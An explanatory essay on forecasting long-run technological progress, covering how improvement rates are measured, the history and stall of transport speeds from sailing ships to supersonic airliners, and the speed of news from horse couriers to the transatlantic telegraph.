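# Comparing Rates of Advance in Transport, Communication and Other Technologies to Forecast the Long Run

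## What does it mean to say that a technology advances at a certain rate?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques will do, when they will do it, and how widely people will use them. It grew into a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted early notice of inventions that might matter to its armed forces. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) dates its modern beginning to a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces. Much of the field now relies on trend extrapolation, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes as fitting a curve to a technology's past record and then extending the curve forward.

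Some technologies improve by a few per cent a year for generations, others double in a year or two, and some advance quickly for decades and then stall. Anyone forecasting the next fifty or five hundred years has to decide how to interpret these differences. Much of the variation comes from what people chose to measure and how they turned the measurements into a rate.

### Rates, doubling times and the logarithmic scale

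A performance measure is a quantity tracked over time for a technology, such as speed, bits per second or cost per unit. The technology itself also has to be defined. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses technology domains, each of which includes all devices that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Optical communication is a domain, but communication as a whole is too broad to be one because telegraph wires and glass fibres rely on different physics.

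The improvement rate is the percentage by which the measure gets better each year. If that percentage stays constant, the measure grows exponentially:

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

Here Q0 is the starting level, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The doubling time is 0.693/k years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The yearly gain is exp(k) − 1, which is almost equal to k for slow technologies and noticeably larger than k for fast ones.

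| | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.023 | 0.347 |
| Improvement rate | 2.3% a year | 41% a year |
| Level after 10 years | 1.26 times the start | 32 times the start |
| Level after 60 years | 4 times the start | about 1.07 billion times the start |

The faster column shows Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore, later head of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Small differences between growth rates also compound. A measure grows 3.3-fold in sixty years at 2% a year and 5.9-fold at 3%. Over three centuries, it grows about 380-fold and 7,100-fold, so an error of one percentage point that matters little in a ten-year plan makes a forecast for the far future unreliable.

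For costs, k is negative when a technology improves, and the same progress can be expressed as two different percentages. If the price of a unit of computing halves every two years, the price falls by 29% a year and the amount of computing a dollar buys rises by 41% a year.

Exponential growth is nearly unreadable on an ordinary chart. In a plot of the faster column, the last two of the sixty years take up half the height, while the first forty fit into the bottom thousandth. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln Q = ln Q0 + kt, a straight line with slope k. A steeper line means faster advance, and a bend means that the rate has changed. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses such a chart to compare solar modules with coal. A watt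 of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price of coal varied within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no clear trend. A logarithmic scale does hide absolute differences, since a fall from $1,910 to $955 takes up as much height as a fall from $1.64 to $0.82.

### S-curves, envelopes and experience

Growth at a constant percentage often meets a ceiling. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its standard form is the logistic curve, Q(t) = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0))), where L is the ceiling and t0 is the time when the measure reaches half of it. Far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, so a forecaster cannot tell from early data which of the two curves a technology is on. Even a forecaster who is sure of the S-shape can get the ceiling badly wrong. Magee (2008),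 in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data and got a ceiling below 10,000, when the real figure had already reached about a billion. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found in simulations that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is complete.

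An envelope curve is the line over the tops of successive S-curves as one technology replaces another. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves*, a forecasting guide for businesses, recommends drawing the curve for each generation, joining their tangents, and extrapolating the joined line. The classic example is the Livingston plot of particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to smash particles together. Each type of machine gained energy quickly and then levelled off, and a new type took over. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes the rise mainly to this succession of new technologies, and less to refinement of existing machines. It is therefore correct to say both that progress in one type of accelerator stalled and that accelerator energy grew steadily for decades. Extrapolating the envelope assumes that new technologies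 will keep arriving, which the earlier curves can't guarantee.

Experience curves track cost against cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If the fall is 20% per doubling, ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11% of where it began. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, this too is a straight line. The rival hypothesis, the generalized Moore's law, holds that each technology improves exponentially with time, at its own rate. If production stops, Wright's law implies that costs stop falling, while the generalized Moore's law implies that they keep falling. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined 62 technologies and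 found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one, and when that happens the two laws give nearly the same forecast. An experience curve also doesn't establish that production causes costs to fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that research spending and economies of scale also play a part, and that causation can run backwards, with lower prices bringing in more buyers and so more production. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, suggest that experience curves suit a single design in a given factory, while time trends suit longer histories that span many designs.

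### What to measure

A technology's best performance can advance at a different rate from its typical performance. Frontier performance is the best that anyone has achieved by a given date. Singh and colleagues define long-term improvement by these record-breaking designs, which makes sense for studying what engineers can do. But a series of records can never fall, and it can diverge from ordinary experience for a long time. If the fastest aircraft stopped getting faster while more people switched from ships to aircraft, the frontier would be flat, but the average traveller's speed would still rise.

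Even at the frontier, no single number measures how far a technology has advanced. Nagy and colleagues note that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost, and that one car may be faster while another is cheaper. They chose inflation-adjusted cost per unit because it allows comparison across many products, but they concede that the unit itself changes, since a transistor on a modern chip differs from the separate component of the same name. Whether processors have stalled also depends on which quantity is measured. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes clock frequency and single-thread performance (how fast a chip works through one sequence of instructions) as having reached a plateau, or at least slowed sharply. Yet in a test that Tsai and colleagues summarise, other researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014, and every count from then until 2018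 fell within the forecast range.

Some of a technology's apparent progress comes only from spending more on it. Magee prefers measures that divide an output by an input, such as watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar, and the history of colliders (accelerators that fire two beams at each other) suggests why. Their energy has risen by about five orders of magnitude since the 1960s, but Shiltsev (2023), in *Ultimate Colliders*, adds that their size, power consumption and cost rose too. Energy per dollar has therefore risen less than energy per machine.

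Particle accelerators also show how the choice of unit can change a rate of advance. In a collider, the energy available for making new particles is about 2E, where E is the energy of each beam. When a beam hits a stationary target, the available energy is only about √(2Emc²), where m is the mass of a target particle and c is the speed of light. The usual Livingston plot shows the energy a beam would need to match a collider's collisions by hitting a stationary proton. By that measure, the Large Hadron Collider, whose collisions reach 13,600 GeV (billion electronvolts), is plotted at close to 100 million GeV. The conversion squares the collision energy, which doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. The reference line on Shiltsev's chart rises tenfold per decade, or 26% a year; for the same machines, the Livingston unit turns this into a hundredfold rise per decade, or 58% a year. AI Impacts,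 a group that compiles histories of technological progress, says in *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* that it is unsure why physicists use this unit, except that it allows comparison with older machines. The physics magazine Symmetry published the plot without explaining the unit and had to add a correction to its *Livingston plot*.

In communication, the choice of measure is often between capacity, the amount of information a system carries per unit of time, and latency, the delay between sending a message and its arrival. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) compares four computer technologies over 20 to 25 years. The capacity of Ethernet, the standard for wiring local networks, rose a thousandfold, from 10 million bits per second in 1978 to 10 billion in 2003, while its latency fell only about fifteenfold, from 3,000 microseconds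 to 190. Across all four technologies, in the time that capacity doubled, latency improved by a factor of no more than 1.2 to 1.4. This is partly because engineers can increase capacity by adding channels, but the time a signal takes to cover a given distance is limited by the speed of light.

A technology's advance can also be measured by how its use spreads. The share of households using it cannot pass 100%, so adoption must level off, which is one reason S-curves fit it so naturally. Performance has no such built-in limit. Singh and colleagues argue that S-shaped flattening in performance mostly occurs in single components or firms, or in short stretches of a noisy exponential, and does not persist across a whole domain. Adoption and performance therefore need separate treatment, as in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) and *Exploring the relationship between technological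 improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017). Adoption is arguably more important to society. Magee cites the view of Arnulf Grübler, a historian of energy and transport technology, that an invention without users may be "a triumph of human ingenuity" and still change nothing.

A 10% gain in one measure isn't necessarily equivalent to a 10% gain in another. A change of unit can double a rate, as it does for accelerators. The benefit of a gain also depends on the starting point. Doubling the speed of a six-hour journey cuts it to three hours, a second doubling cuts it to ninety minutes, and a third cuts it to forty-five. These doublings are equal steps on a logarithmic chart, but the first saves the traveller three hours and the third saves forty-five minutes. The benefit depends on household budgets too. Halving the price of something that takes 30% of a household's spending frees 15% of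 its budget, while halving the price of something that takes 1% frees 0.5%. This calculation ignores the new uses that a lower price makes possible, which can be the larger part of the gain. Magee acknowledges that measures of technical performance count every improvement, whether its social effect is large or small. So even if communication has improved ten times as fast as transport by these measures, that doesn't establish which has benefited people more.

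### Whether rates differ, change or last

We can largely tell whether two technologies have improved at different rates by comparing the slopes of their past performance on a logarithmic chart. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* cites measured rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, so many pairs of technologies have clearly improved at different rates.

A change in one technology's rate of advance appears as a bend in its line, but it is harder to establish because chance also bends lines. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, a series that moves by a steady average step plus random shocks whose effects persist. A few unlucky years therefore shift the whole later path, which can look like a slowdown on a chart even though the average step has not changed. A difference between two technologies does not show whether either one's rate is changing, since both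 can keep a constant rate for a century while the gap between them grows enormous, and both can slow down together.

A line that fits past data well does not establish that the rate will last. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes difficult once the forces behind a trend change substantially, and a chart of the trend does not show those forces. Processor clock frequency rose for decades before it levelled off, and on a logarithmic scale its early record would have been hard to distinguish from that of a measure that kept rising.

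## How fast has transport improved, and has it stopped?

Before the railway, people travelled at the speed of a horse or sailing ship, and that speed rose very slowly. It then climbed for over a century, but airliners today fly no faster than the jets that began regular transatlantic service in 1958. Since then, flying has become much cheaper and safer, and the average person covers more distance in a year, so transport has kept advancing by measures other than speed.

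### Records and ordinary journeys

A galloping horse reaches just over 40 km/h but can hold that pace for only a few kilometres, according to Smil's *Speed* (2025), a survey of speed in nature and technology. Ancient ships with simple square sails could rarely exceed 7 km/h. The best nineteenth-century clippers averaged about 25 km/h on record runs between continents, and Smil estimates that the fastest sailing ships became four to five times as fast between 1500 and 1850. Their speed therefore grew by about 0.4% a year, with a doubling time of at least 150 years.

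Steam eventually changed this. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, listed record speeds for mechanical transport, starting with a steam car of 1784 at 10 to 13 km/h. The *Rocket* locomotive reached 47 km/h in 1829, another locomotive 92 km/h in 1839, and an electric train 210 km/h in 1903. Aircraft went from 64 km/h in 1905 to 655 km/h in 1931 and 3,331 km/h in 1965. Lienhard fitted this rise as tenfold every thirty years, compared with less than a doubling for land transport.

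Hardly anyone has travelled at these record speeds, and ordinary passengers went much more slowly.

| | Frontier performance | Ordinary passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | just above 40 km/h, briefly | 10–15 km/h by stagecoach around 1830 |
| Sailing ship | 25 km/h, averaged over a record run | 5–10 km/h across the Atlantic |
| Railway | 210 km/h (1903), 575 km/h (2007) | about 50 km/h in the late 1800s, 250–350 km/h on today's fast lines |
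| Car | 100 km/h (1902), nearly 1,000 km/h (1965), 1,228 km/h (1997) | 100–130 km/h on a motorway |
| Propeller aircraft | 655 km/h (1931) | about 300 km/h in a Douglas DC-3 (1936) |
| Jet aircraft | 3,331 km/h (1965), 3,530 km/h (1976) | about 900 km/h since 1958 |
| Rocket | 7,274 km/h in the X-15 rocket plane (1967), 39,897 km/h in Apollo 10 (1969) | no regular service |

The estimated growth rate of aircraft speed depends heavily on the starting point. Smil compares the Wright brothers' longest flight of 17 December 1903, at 4.4 metres per second, with the Boeing 707, which entered transatlantic service in 1958 and flew at 250 metres per second. Speed rose more than fiftyfold in those 55 years, or about 7.6% a year. But the Wrights were flying into a headwind of more than 30 km/h, so their ground speed understates how fast their aircraft could fly. Starting from Lienhard's figure for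 1905, the gain is fourteenfold, or about 5% a year. The cruising speed of airliners also rose by about 5% a year from the DC-3 in 1936 to the 707 in 1958, doubling roughly every fourteen years.

Airliner speeds then stopped rising. The 707 cruised at 896 km/h, and Smil puts today's jetliners at Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound), or about 900 km/h at cruising height. Scheduled times on many routes have lengthened a little because airlines fly slightly slower to save fuel and allow for congestion.

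Concorde was the one lasting exception. It carried its first passengers in 1976, flew at Mach 2 and halved the travel time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Only British Airways and Air France operated it, with fourteen aircraft between them. A crash outside Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people. Flights resumed the next year, but demand was weak and maintenance costs were rising, so the airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. The top speed of scheduled passenger flight fell by more than half that year. Few travellers would have noticed, because British Airways carried only about 2.5 million people on Concorde in 27 years, while the world's airlines carried more than 1.6 billion passengers in 2003.

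### What kept improving

In the United States, the inflation-adjusted price of flying a mile roughly halved in the four decades after the government stopped setting fares in 1978. That is a fall of about 1.7% a year, which is slow compared with electronics but enough to let people fly who had never been able to afford it.

Safety improved much faster. In *Airline safety*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by about 7% a year, so airliners became safer at a higher percentage rate than they had ever become faster. This comparison slightly overstates the progress in safety, because the early risk to any one traveller was already small, and the whole improvement removed fewer than three deaths per million boardings.

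Kharina and Rutherford (2015), in *Fuel efficiency trends for new commercial jet aircraft*, found that the average fuel burn of new jets fell by about 45% between 1968 and 2014, or 1.3% a year. The starting point again matters, because Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst (2005), in *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft*, calculated that the last piston-engined airliners of the 1950s used about as little fuel per seat as the average jet flying half a century later. The first jets were faster but burned much more fuel, and engineers took decades to reverse that increase.

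Distance travelled per person also kept rising. *The Past and Future of Global Mobility* (Schafer and Victor, 1997) estimated that the average person covered 1,820 km by car, bus, train or aircraft in 1960 and 4,390 km in 1990. This was a rise of 3% a year, during three decades in which the cruising speed of all but a few airliners was flat. *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998) put the growth in distance travelled per American since 1880 at 2.7% a year with walking included and 4.6% without it. The higher figure partly reflects people riding where they used to walk.

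### The travel-time budget

People can travel further each year even when the fastest vehicles they use aren't getting any faster. The usual explanation is that they switch from slow vehicles to fast ones and spend about the same time travelling. Yacov Zahavi, a transport analyst who worked for the World Bank and the US Department of Transportation in the 1970s, found that travellers in very different cities spent a little over an hour a day travelling. He called this a travel-time budget. If that time is fixed, the distance people travel grows in proportion to their average speed.

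*The future mobility of the world population* (Schafer and Victor, 2000) builds a forecasting model on this idea. It assumes that people travel for an average of 1.1 hours a day, or about 400 hours a year, and spend a predictable share of their income on travel. As incomes rise, people can afford to travel farther, but they have to go faster to fit the extra distance into the same time. Dividing the 4,390 km that the average person travelled in 1990 by 400 hours gives a speed of about 11 km/h, which is only approximate because the distance leaves out walking. Average speed could rise a lot without faster aircraft, since someone who switches from walking to taking a bus travels four or five times as fast.

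Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, extended the argument back thousands of years. A person who walks at 5 km/h and will spend half an hour each way can live 2.5 km from the centre of town, and he noted that the walls of large ancient cities were seldom more than about 5 km across. He traced Berlin's growth from a city of that size as faster modes of transport, from horse trams to electric trams, underground trains and cars, extended its edge. These examples are suggestive but weak evidence for a law, because they were chosen after the fact and a city's size also depends on food, water, defence and the cost of building.

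Surveys provide a better test of Zahavi's idea. In Britain, the average distance travelled per person rose by more than half between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, while the time spent travelling stayed close to an hour a day, which is consistent with the idea. American surveys fit it less well. *Two Minutes per Person per Day Each Year* (Toole-Holt, Polzin and Pendyala, 2005) found that daily travel time grew by about two minutes every year from 1983 to 2001. That adds up to more than half an hour, although part of the increase came from survey takers getting better at recording short trips. *TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004), a review of the research, concluded that travel time is not constant except perhaps at the most aggregate level. It varies with income, employment, sex, car ownership and place of residence.

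Whether a city appears to confirm the travel-time budget can also depend on which definition researchers choose. Zahavi counted people who had travelled that day, while other researchers average over everyone, including those who stayed at home. The budget seems usable as a rough regularity for large populations, accurate to within perhaps twenty or thirty minutes. Nobody has shown that a faster vehicle leaves any particular person's travel time unchanged. The budget is useful for forecasting because it implies that distance per person can rise for decades after top speeds stall, but only until most people already use the fastest modes they can afford.

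### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Physics made the next step expensive. Anderson (1995), in *The History of Transportation, with a Peak into the Future*, sorts twentieth-century aircraft into strut-and-wire biplanes, propeller-driven monoplanes and jets, and charts the fall in drag as designers moved from one generation to the next. Close to the speed of sound, a new source of drag appears, because the aircraft starts to create shock waves. The effect on fuel follows from a simple relation. For an aircraft of a given weight, the fuel burned per kilometre is proportional to

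c / (V × L/D)

where V is speed, c is the fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 747, which helped. But its lift-to-drag ratio was a little over 7, against about 17 for the 747, and its engines burned nearly twice as much fuel per unit of thrust. Taken together, these figures mean about twice as much fuel to move each tonne one kilometre. Concorde also weighed more per seat, so the gap per passenger was wider still.

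Flying faster also heats the aircraft. When air is brought to rest against the nose, its temperature in kelvins is multiplied by 1 + 0.2M², where M is the Mach number. At cruising height, where the surrounding air is at about −56°C, the air at the nose reaches −25°C at Mach 0.85, 117°C at Mach 2 and 333°C at Mach 3. A passenger on Concorde's last flight found the windows warm to the touch, according to National Geographic. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken badly before Mach 3, so Lockheed built the SR-71 spy plane, the fastest jet on record, largely out of titanium.

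Concorde proved that supersonic travel was possible despite these obstacles, but they made speed more expensive, and airlines could then decide whether passengers would pay for it. The clearest evidence that they wouldn't comes from two aircraft designed to fly below the speed of sound, which would not have made a sonic boom in normal service and were not subject to any speed ban. In the early 1960s Convair sold its 990 as the fastest airliner available, a little quicker than the 707, but built only 37 of them. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98. Airlines told the company they preferred lower costs, and the next year Boeing dropped the design in favour of what became the fuel-saving 787.

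Sonic booms are still a major obstacle to faster air travel. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a rule proposed by the US aviation regulator, explains that an aircraft moving faster than sound makes shock waves along its whole length. As these spread, they merge into two sharp compressions, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a crack like thunder. In 1964 the US government tested the effect on Oklahoma City with about eight booms a day for six months, and around a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. It explained that it was targeting the boom rather than speed itself, but researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of boom.

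The ban on overland supersonic flight cannot have started the stall, because airliner speeds had already been flat for fifteen years. Congress cut off money for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. Those decisions weren't wholly independent of the ban, because the FAA had been considering it since 1970 and airlines could anticipate it. The ban also did lasting damage to the business case by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which left manufacturers with fewer sales over which to spread development costs. But the Atlantic stayed open, and demand there supported only a handful of aircraft.

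Fuel prices fit the dates no better. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, just before Concorde entered service, which was bad timing for an aircraft that burned so much fuel. But oil became cheap again in 1986 and stayed fairly cheap until about 2000, and no manufacturer launched a faster airliner in those years.

Lienhard suggested in 1979 that little motivation remained for raising air speeds, because starting, stopping and turning already determined how soon a person arrived. Time spent at airports strengthens this argument. Suppose a trip from New York to London takes seven hours in the air and four on the ground. Doubling the flight speed cuts the journey from eleven hours to seven and a half, so the traveller's overall speed rises by only 47%. On a ninety-minute flight with three hours on the ground, the gain is only 20%. This explains the lack of interest in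 faster short flights well, but it is a poor explanation for London to Sydney, where doubling the speed would save about ten hours.

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, gives a more sweeping explanation in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He argues that the energy available to industrial civilisation grew by about 7% a year for some three centuries, with 3% coming from population, 2% from energy use per person and 2% from efficiency. In the 1970s, American energy use per person stopped rising. Hall found that, among the technologies science fiction writers had predicted, those needing a lot of energy mostly failed to appear, while those needing little, such as computing and communication, did well. He blames regulation, lawsuits and a cultural hostility to energy use, and thinks that private flying machines would otherwise be common.

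His case is strongest for small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a drop that physical limits can't explain. Makers blamed the cost of liability claims. After Congress limited claims over old aircraft in 1994, production recovered, but only to about 3,000 a year, which suggests that lawsuits were only part of the cause.

The argument is much weaker for airliners. Their speed levelled off fifteen years before American energy use did. Airlines also kept using more energy after the 1970s, as world consumption of jet fuel grew several times over, but they used it to carry more people at the same speed. The Soviet Union's supersonic Tu-144 comes close to a test of the regulatory half of the theory. It had a state sponsor and faced no American regulators or plaintiffs' lawyers, yet it flew only 55 passenger flights in 1977 and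 1978 before the authorities withdrew it as unreliable and expensive to run. Speed therefore probably stalled mainly because going faster cost more than most passengers would pay for the time saved, while the sonic boom and the ban closed off much of the remaining market.

### The half-orbit floor

Even without the stall, the speed of travel between points on Earth would be nearing a limit. Two places on opposite sides of the planet are 20,000 km apart, a trip of 22 hours at 900 km/h. The practical minimum is about 45 minutes, the time a spacecraft in low orbit takes to go halfway around the Earth.

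The reason is that a craft coasting above the atmosphere has only gravity to bend its path around the Earth. Let R be the radius of the Earth and μ a constant that measures the strength of its gravity. For any unpowered path between two opposite points on the surface, the angle the craft sweeps out each second, as seen from the Earth's centre, is √(μR)/r², where r is its distance from that centre. It sweeps fastest when r is smallest, and r can't be less than R without hitting the ground. The shortest possible trip therefore skims the surface and takes

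π√(R³/μ) ≈ 42 minutes.

Air makes that path impossible. At heights of 200 to 400 km, half an orbit takes 44 to 46 minutes. A more powerful launch would throw the craft higher and lengthen the trip. A faster trip would require engines that push the craft towards the Earth the whole way. Halving the time means doubling the speed, which requires four times as much inward force. Gravity supplies a quarter of that force, so the engines would have to supply the rest, and the passengers would feel three times their normal weight for about twenty minutes.

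Travel at 900 km/h is about thirty times slower than this floor allows. If airliners had kept improving at the 5% a year of 1936 to 1958, they would have reached the floor in about 2026, so progress would have had to level off around now anyway. Instead it levelled off some seventy years earlier, at a speed that was not a physical limit.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Boom Supersonic, an American company, is developing an airliner called Overture. InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives its planned cruising speed as about 1,800 km/h, its capacity as 60 to 80 seats, and its New York–London flight time as about three and a half hours. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew at about 2,150 km/h, so Overture would be slower even if it succeeds. Its advantage would be fuel economy, because its engines are meant to cruise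 without afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust.

On 21 November Boom briefly ran the prototype core of its engine for the first time, on the second attempt. The same core will go into a 42-megawatt gas turbine to power data centres, and Boom plans to sell the turbine before its Overture airliner. The turbine business could pay for the airliner or distract from it. Boom's target for Overture has been 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, one of its first customers, said in October, "It's not going to happen in '29", as EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports.

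Smil is scathing about Boom's longer-term aim of flying anywhere in four hours for $100. Covering 20,000 km in that time would mean flying at about Mach 4.7, nearly 50% faster than the SR-71. By the heating formula above, the air at the nose would reach about 900°C.

NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its X-59 research aircraft has a long, thin shape that should stop the shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a soft thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1, according to D'Urso (2026), in *NASA's X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic*. A week later it reached its design conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. Ryan (2026), in *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, lists flights over communities as the next stage. Those flights matter most because NASA has to ask people on the ground how annoying the sound is.

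American law may change before those results are in. The FAA's proposal would repeal the 1973 ban and allow supersonic flight over land if the boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot (about 5 pascals) to surface air pressure. Concorde's boom was around 2 pounds per square foot, so the limit would still bar an aircraft like it from supersonic flight over land. Aerospace America, an industry magazine, notes that the limit measures pressure, not loudness or annoyance. Comments closed on 17 August, and an executive order gives the FAA until 6 June 2027 to settle the standard. A second rule must then set noise limits for take-off, landing and cruise, according to AAAE's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule to Enable Supersonic Flight Over Land*, an alert for airport managers. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would push the FAA to end the ban, as Tech Times' *NASA X-59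 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reports.

Boom's way of meeting such a limit gives up much of the speed. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at altitude, so the shock waves from an aircraft flying only slightly faster than sound bend back upwards before they reach the surface. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, achieved this effect, known as Mach cutoff. In still air it works only up to about Mach 1.15, the ratio of the speed of sound near the ground to the speed of sound at altitude. That is 35% faster than today's airliners and would save a little over an hour on a five-hour flight across the United States. Flights could still use the full Mach 1.7 only over water.

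Railways have made slower but steadier progress. Japan's first high-speed line opened in 1964 at 210 km/h, and Chinese trains were carrying passengers at 350 km/h by 2008, a gain of 1.2% a year. China has since built the CR450, a train designed to run at 400 km/h in service. Access to high-speed trains has grown more than their speed. China had almost no high-speed line twenty years before the end of 2024, when it had about 48,000 km.

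Maglev trains, which float above the track on magnets, are faster but rare. A Japanese one reached 603 km/h with people on board in 2015. A line using that technology between Tokyo and Nagoya was due to open in 2027 but is now expected in the mid-2030s at the earliest, after years of dispute over how tunnelling would affect a river. Shanghai's short airport line once ran at 431 km/h and now runs at about 300 km/h, slower than China's fastest conventional trains.

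The top speed of crewed spaceflight plateaued in the 1960s. Apollo 10 reached 39,897 km/h on its way home from the Moon in May 1969. Gravity largely determines that speed, since any spacecraft falling back from the Moon's distance meets the atmosphere at about 11 km per second. Going much faster would require either sending people to another planet by a fast route or building engines powerful enough to keep accelerating long after launch.

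## How fast has communication improved?

For most of history, a detailed message moved no faster than the person carrying it. That changed over land in the 1790s, and permanently across the Atlantic in 1866. The delay on a transatlantic message has since fallen from ten days to three hundredths of a second, and it can't be halved again because no signal can travel faster than light. Capacity has kept growing, though, and the price of using it has kept falling.

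### News carried by horse and ship

When Ottoman forces took the Venetian stronghold of Negroponte in 1470, the news needed 19 days to reach Venice. The magazine History Today works this out as 2.65 km/h in a straight line. News was still moving at about that pace more than three centuries later. The economic historian Gregory Clark listed how long reports of famous events took to reach London, in a table that *Speed of Information Travel to London, 1798-1914* (2009) reproduces. Some of its rows, in metric units:

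| Event | Days to reach London | Speed in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Nile, 1798 | 62 | 2.2 km/h |
| Battle of Trafalgar, 1805 | 17 | 4.3 km/h |
| Treaty of Nanking, 1842 | 84 | 4.5 km/h |
| Delhi massacre, 1857 | 46 | 6.1 km/h |
| Assassination of Lincoln, 1865 | 13 | 19 km/h |
| Death of Emperor Maximilian of Mexico, 1867 | 12 | 31 km/h |
| Assassination of Alexander II, St Petersburg, 1881 | 0.46 | 191 km/h |
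| Nobi earthquake, Japan, 1891 | 1 | 397 km/h |

From 1842 to 1891, the speed of news rose almost ninetyfold, or 9.6% a year. The series is noisy because each data point is a single event, and each report took a different route. The Atlantic cable had been open for nearly a year when Maximilian died, so most of the 12 days the news took to arrive were presumably spent getting it from central Mexico to a telegraph line.

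Yrjö Kaukiainen, a Finnish maritime historian, built a more consistent series by following the same routes over time. He measured the delay between ships arriving in foreign ports and the news appearing in *Lloyd's List*, a London shipping newspaper. *Across the Oceans* (Laakso 2007) reports that between 1820 and 1860 the shortest delay fell from 23 days to 10 for New York and from 121 to 25 for Bombay. *Shrinking the World* (Kaukiainen 2001) reports that delays fell on average to about a third, so news sped up by 2.8% a year before any long-distance cable was in regular use. Steamships accounted for much of this improvement, first on short sea routes and later on the oceans. Mail coaches and scheduled sailing ships also got faster, while railways made little difference on the European continent until the late 1840s.

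Kaukiainen adds that on most routes, these decades saved more days than the telegraph did afterwards. News from Bombay arrived 96 days sooner in 1860 than in 1820, and the telegraph could save at most the remaining 25 days. But the telegraph brought a larger proportional gain. The earlier improvements made the news about five times as fast, and a telegraph that delivered it in one day made it 25 times as fast again.

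### Messages without vehicles

The optical telegraph let information travel over land without anyone carrying paper. Wheeler (2018), in *From Gutenberg to Google*, credits this change to the electric telegraph, which came later. In 1794 the French inventor Claude Chappe opened a line of towers between Paris and Lille, about 190 km long. Each tower had pivoting wooden arms, whose positions the operator at the next tower read through a telescope and copied. A symbol travelled the line in about nine minutes, faster than a modern airliner, but a 36-symbol message took about half an hour. The line did not work in fog or darkness, and a chain of towers could not cross an ocean.

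Electric telegraphs worked at night and in fog, and they spread quickly over land after Samuel Morse linked Washington and Baltimore in 1844. Crossing the Atlantic was much harder, and the 1858 cable between Ireland and Newfoundland worked for only a few weeks. Queen Victoria's 99-word greeting took sixteen and a half hours to get through, according to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*. President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours. An engineer then raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and destroyed the insulation after only about 400 messages, according to Conversable Economist (2018).

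The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked out why long cables were so slow. A copper wire surrounded by insulation and seawater stores electric charge along its whole length. A sharp pulse sent into one end therefore comes out of the other as a slow swell, and the operator has to let one swell subside before sending the next. The time this takes is roughly proportional to

R × C × L²

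where R is the wire's resistance per kilometre, C is its capacity to store charge per kilometre, and L is its length. Doubling the length makes the cable four times as slow. Nobody could shorten the ocean, but thicker copper lowered R, thicker insulation lowered C, and Thomson's more sensitive instruments could read fainter signals.

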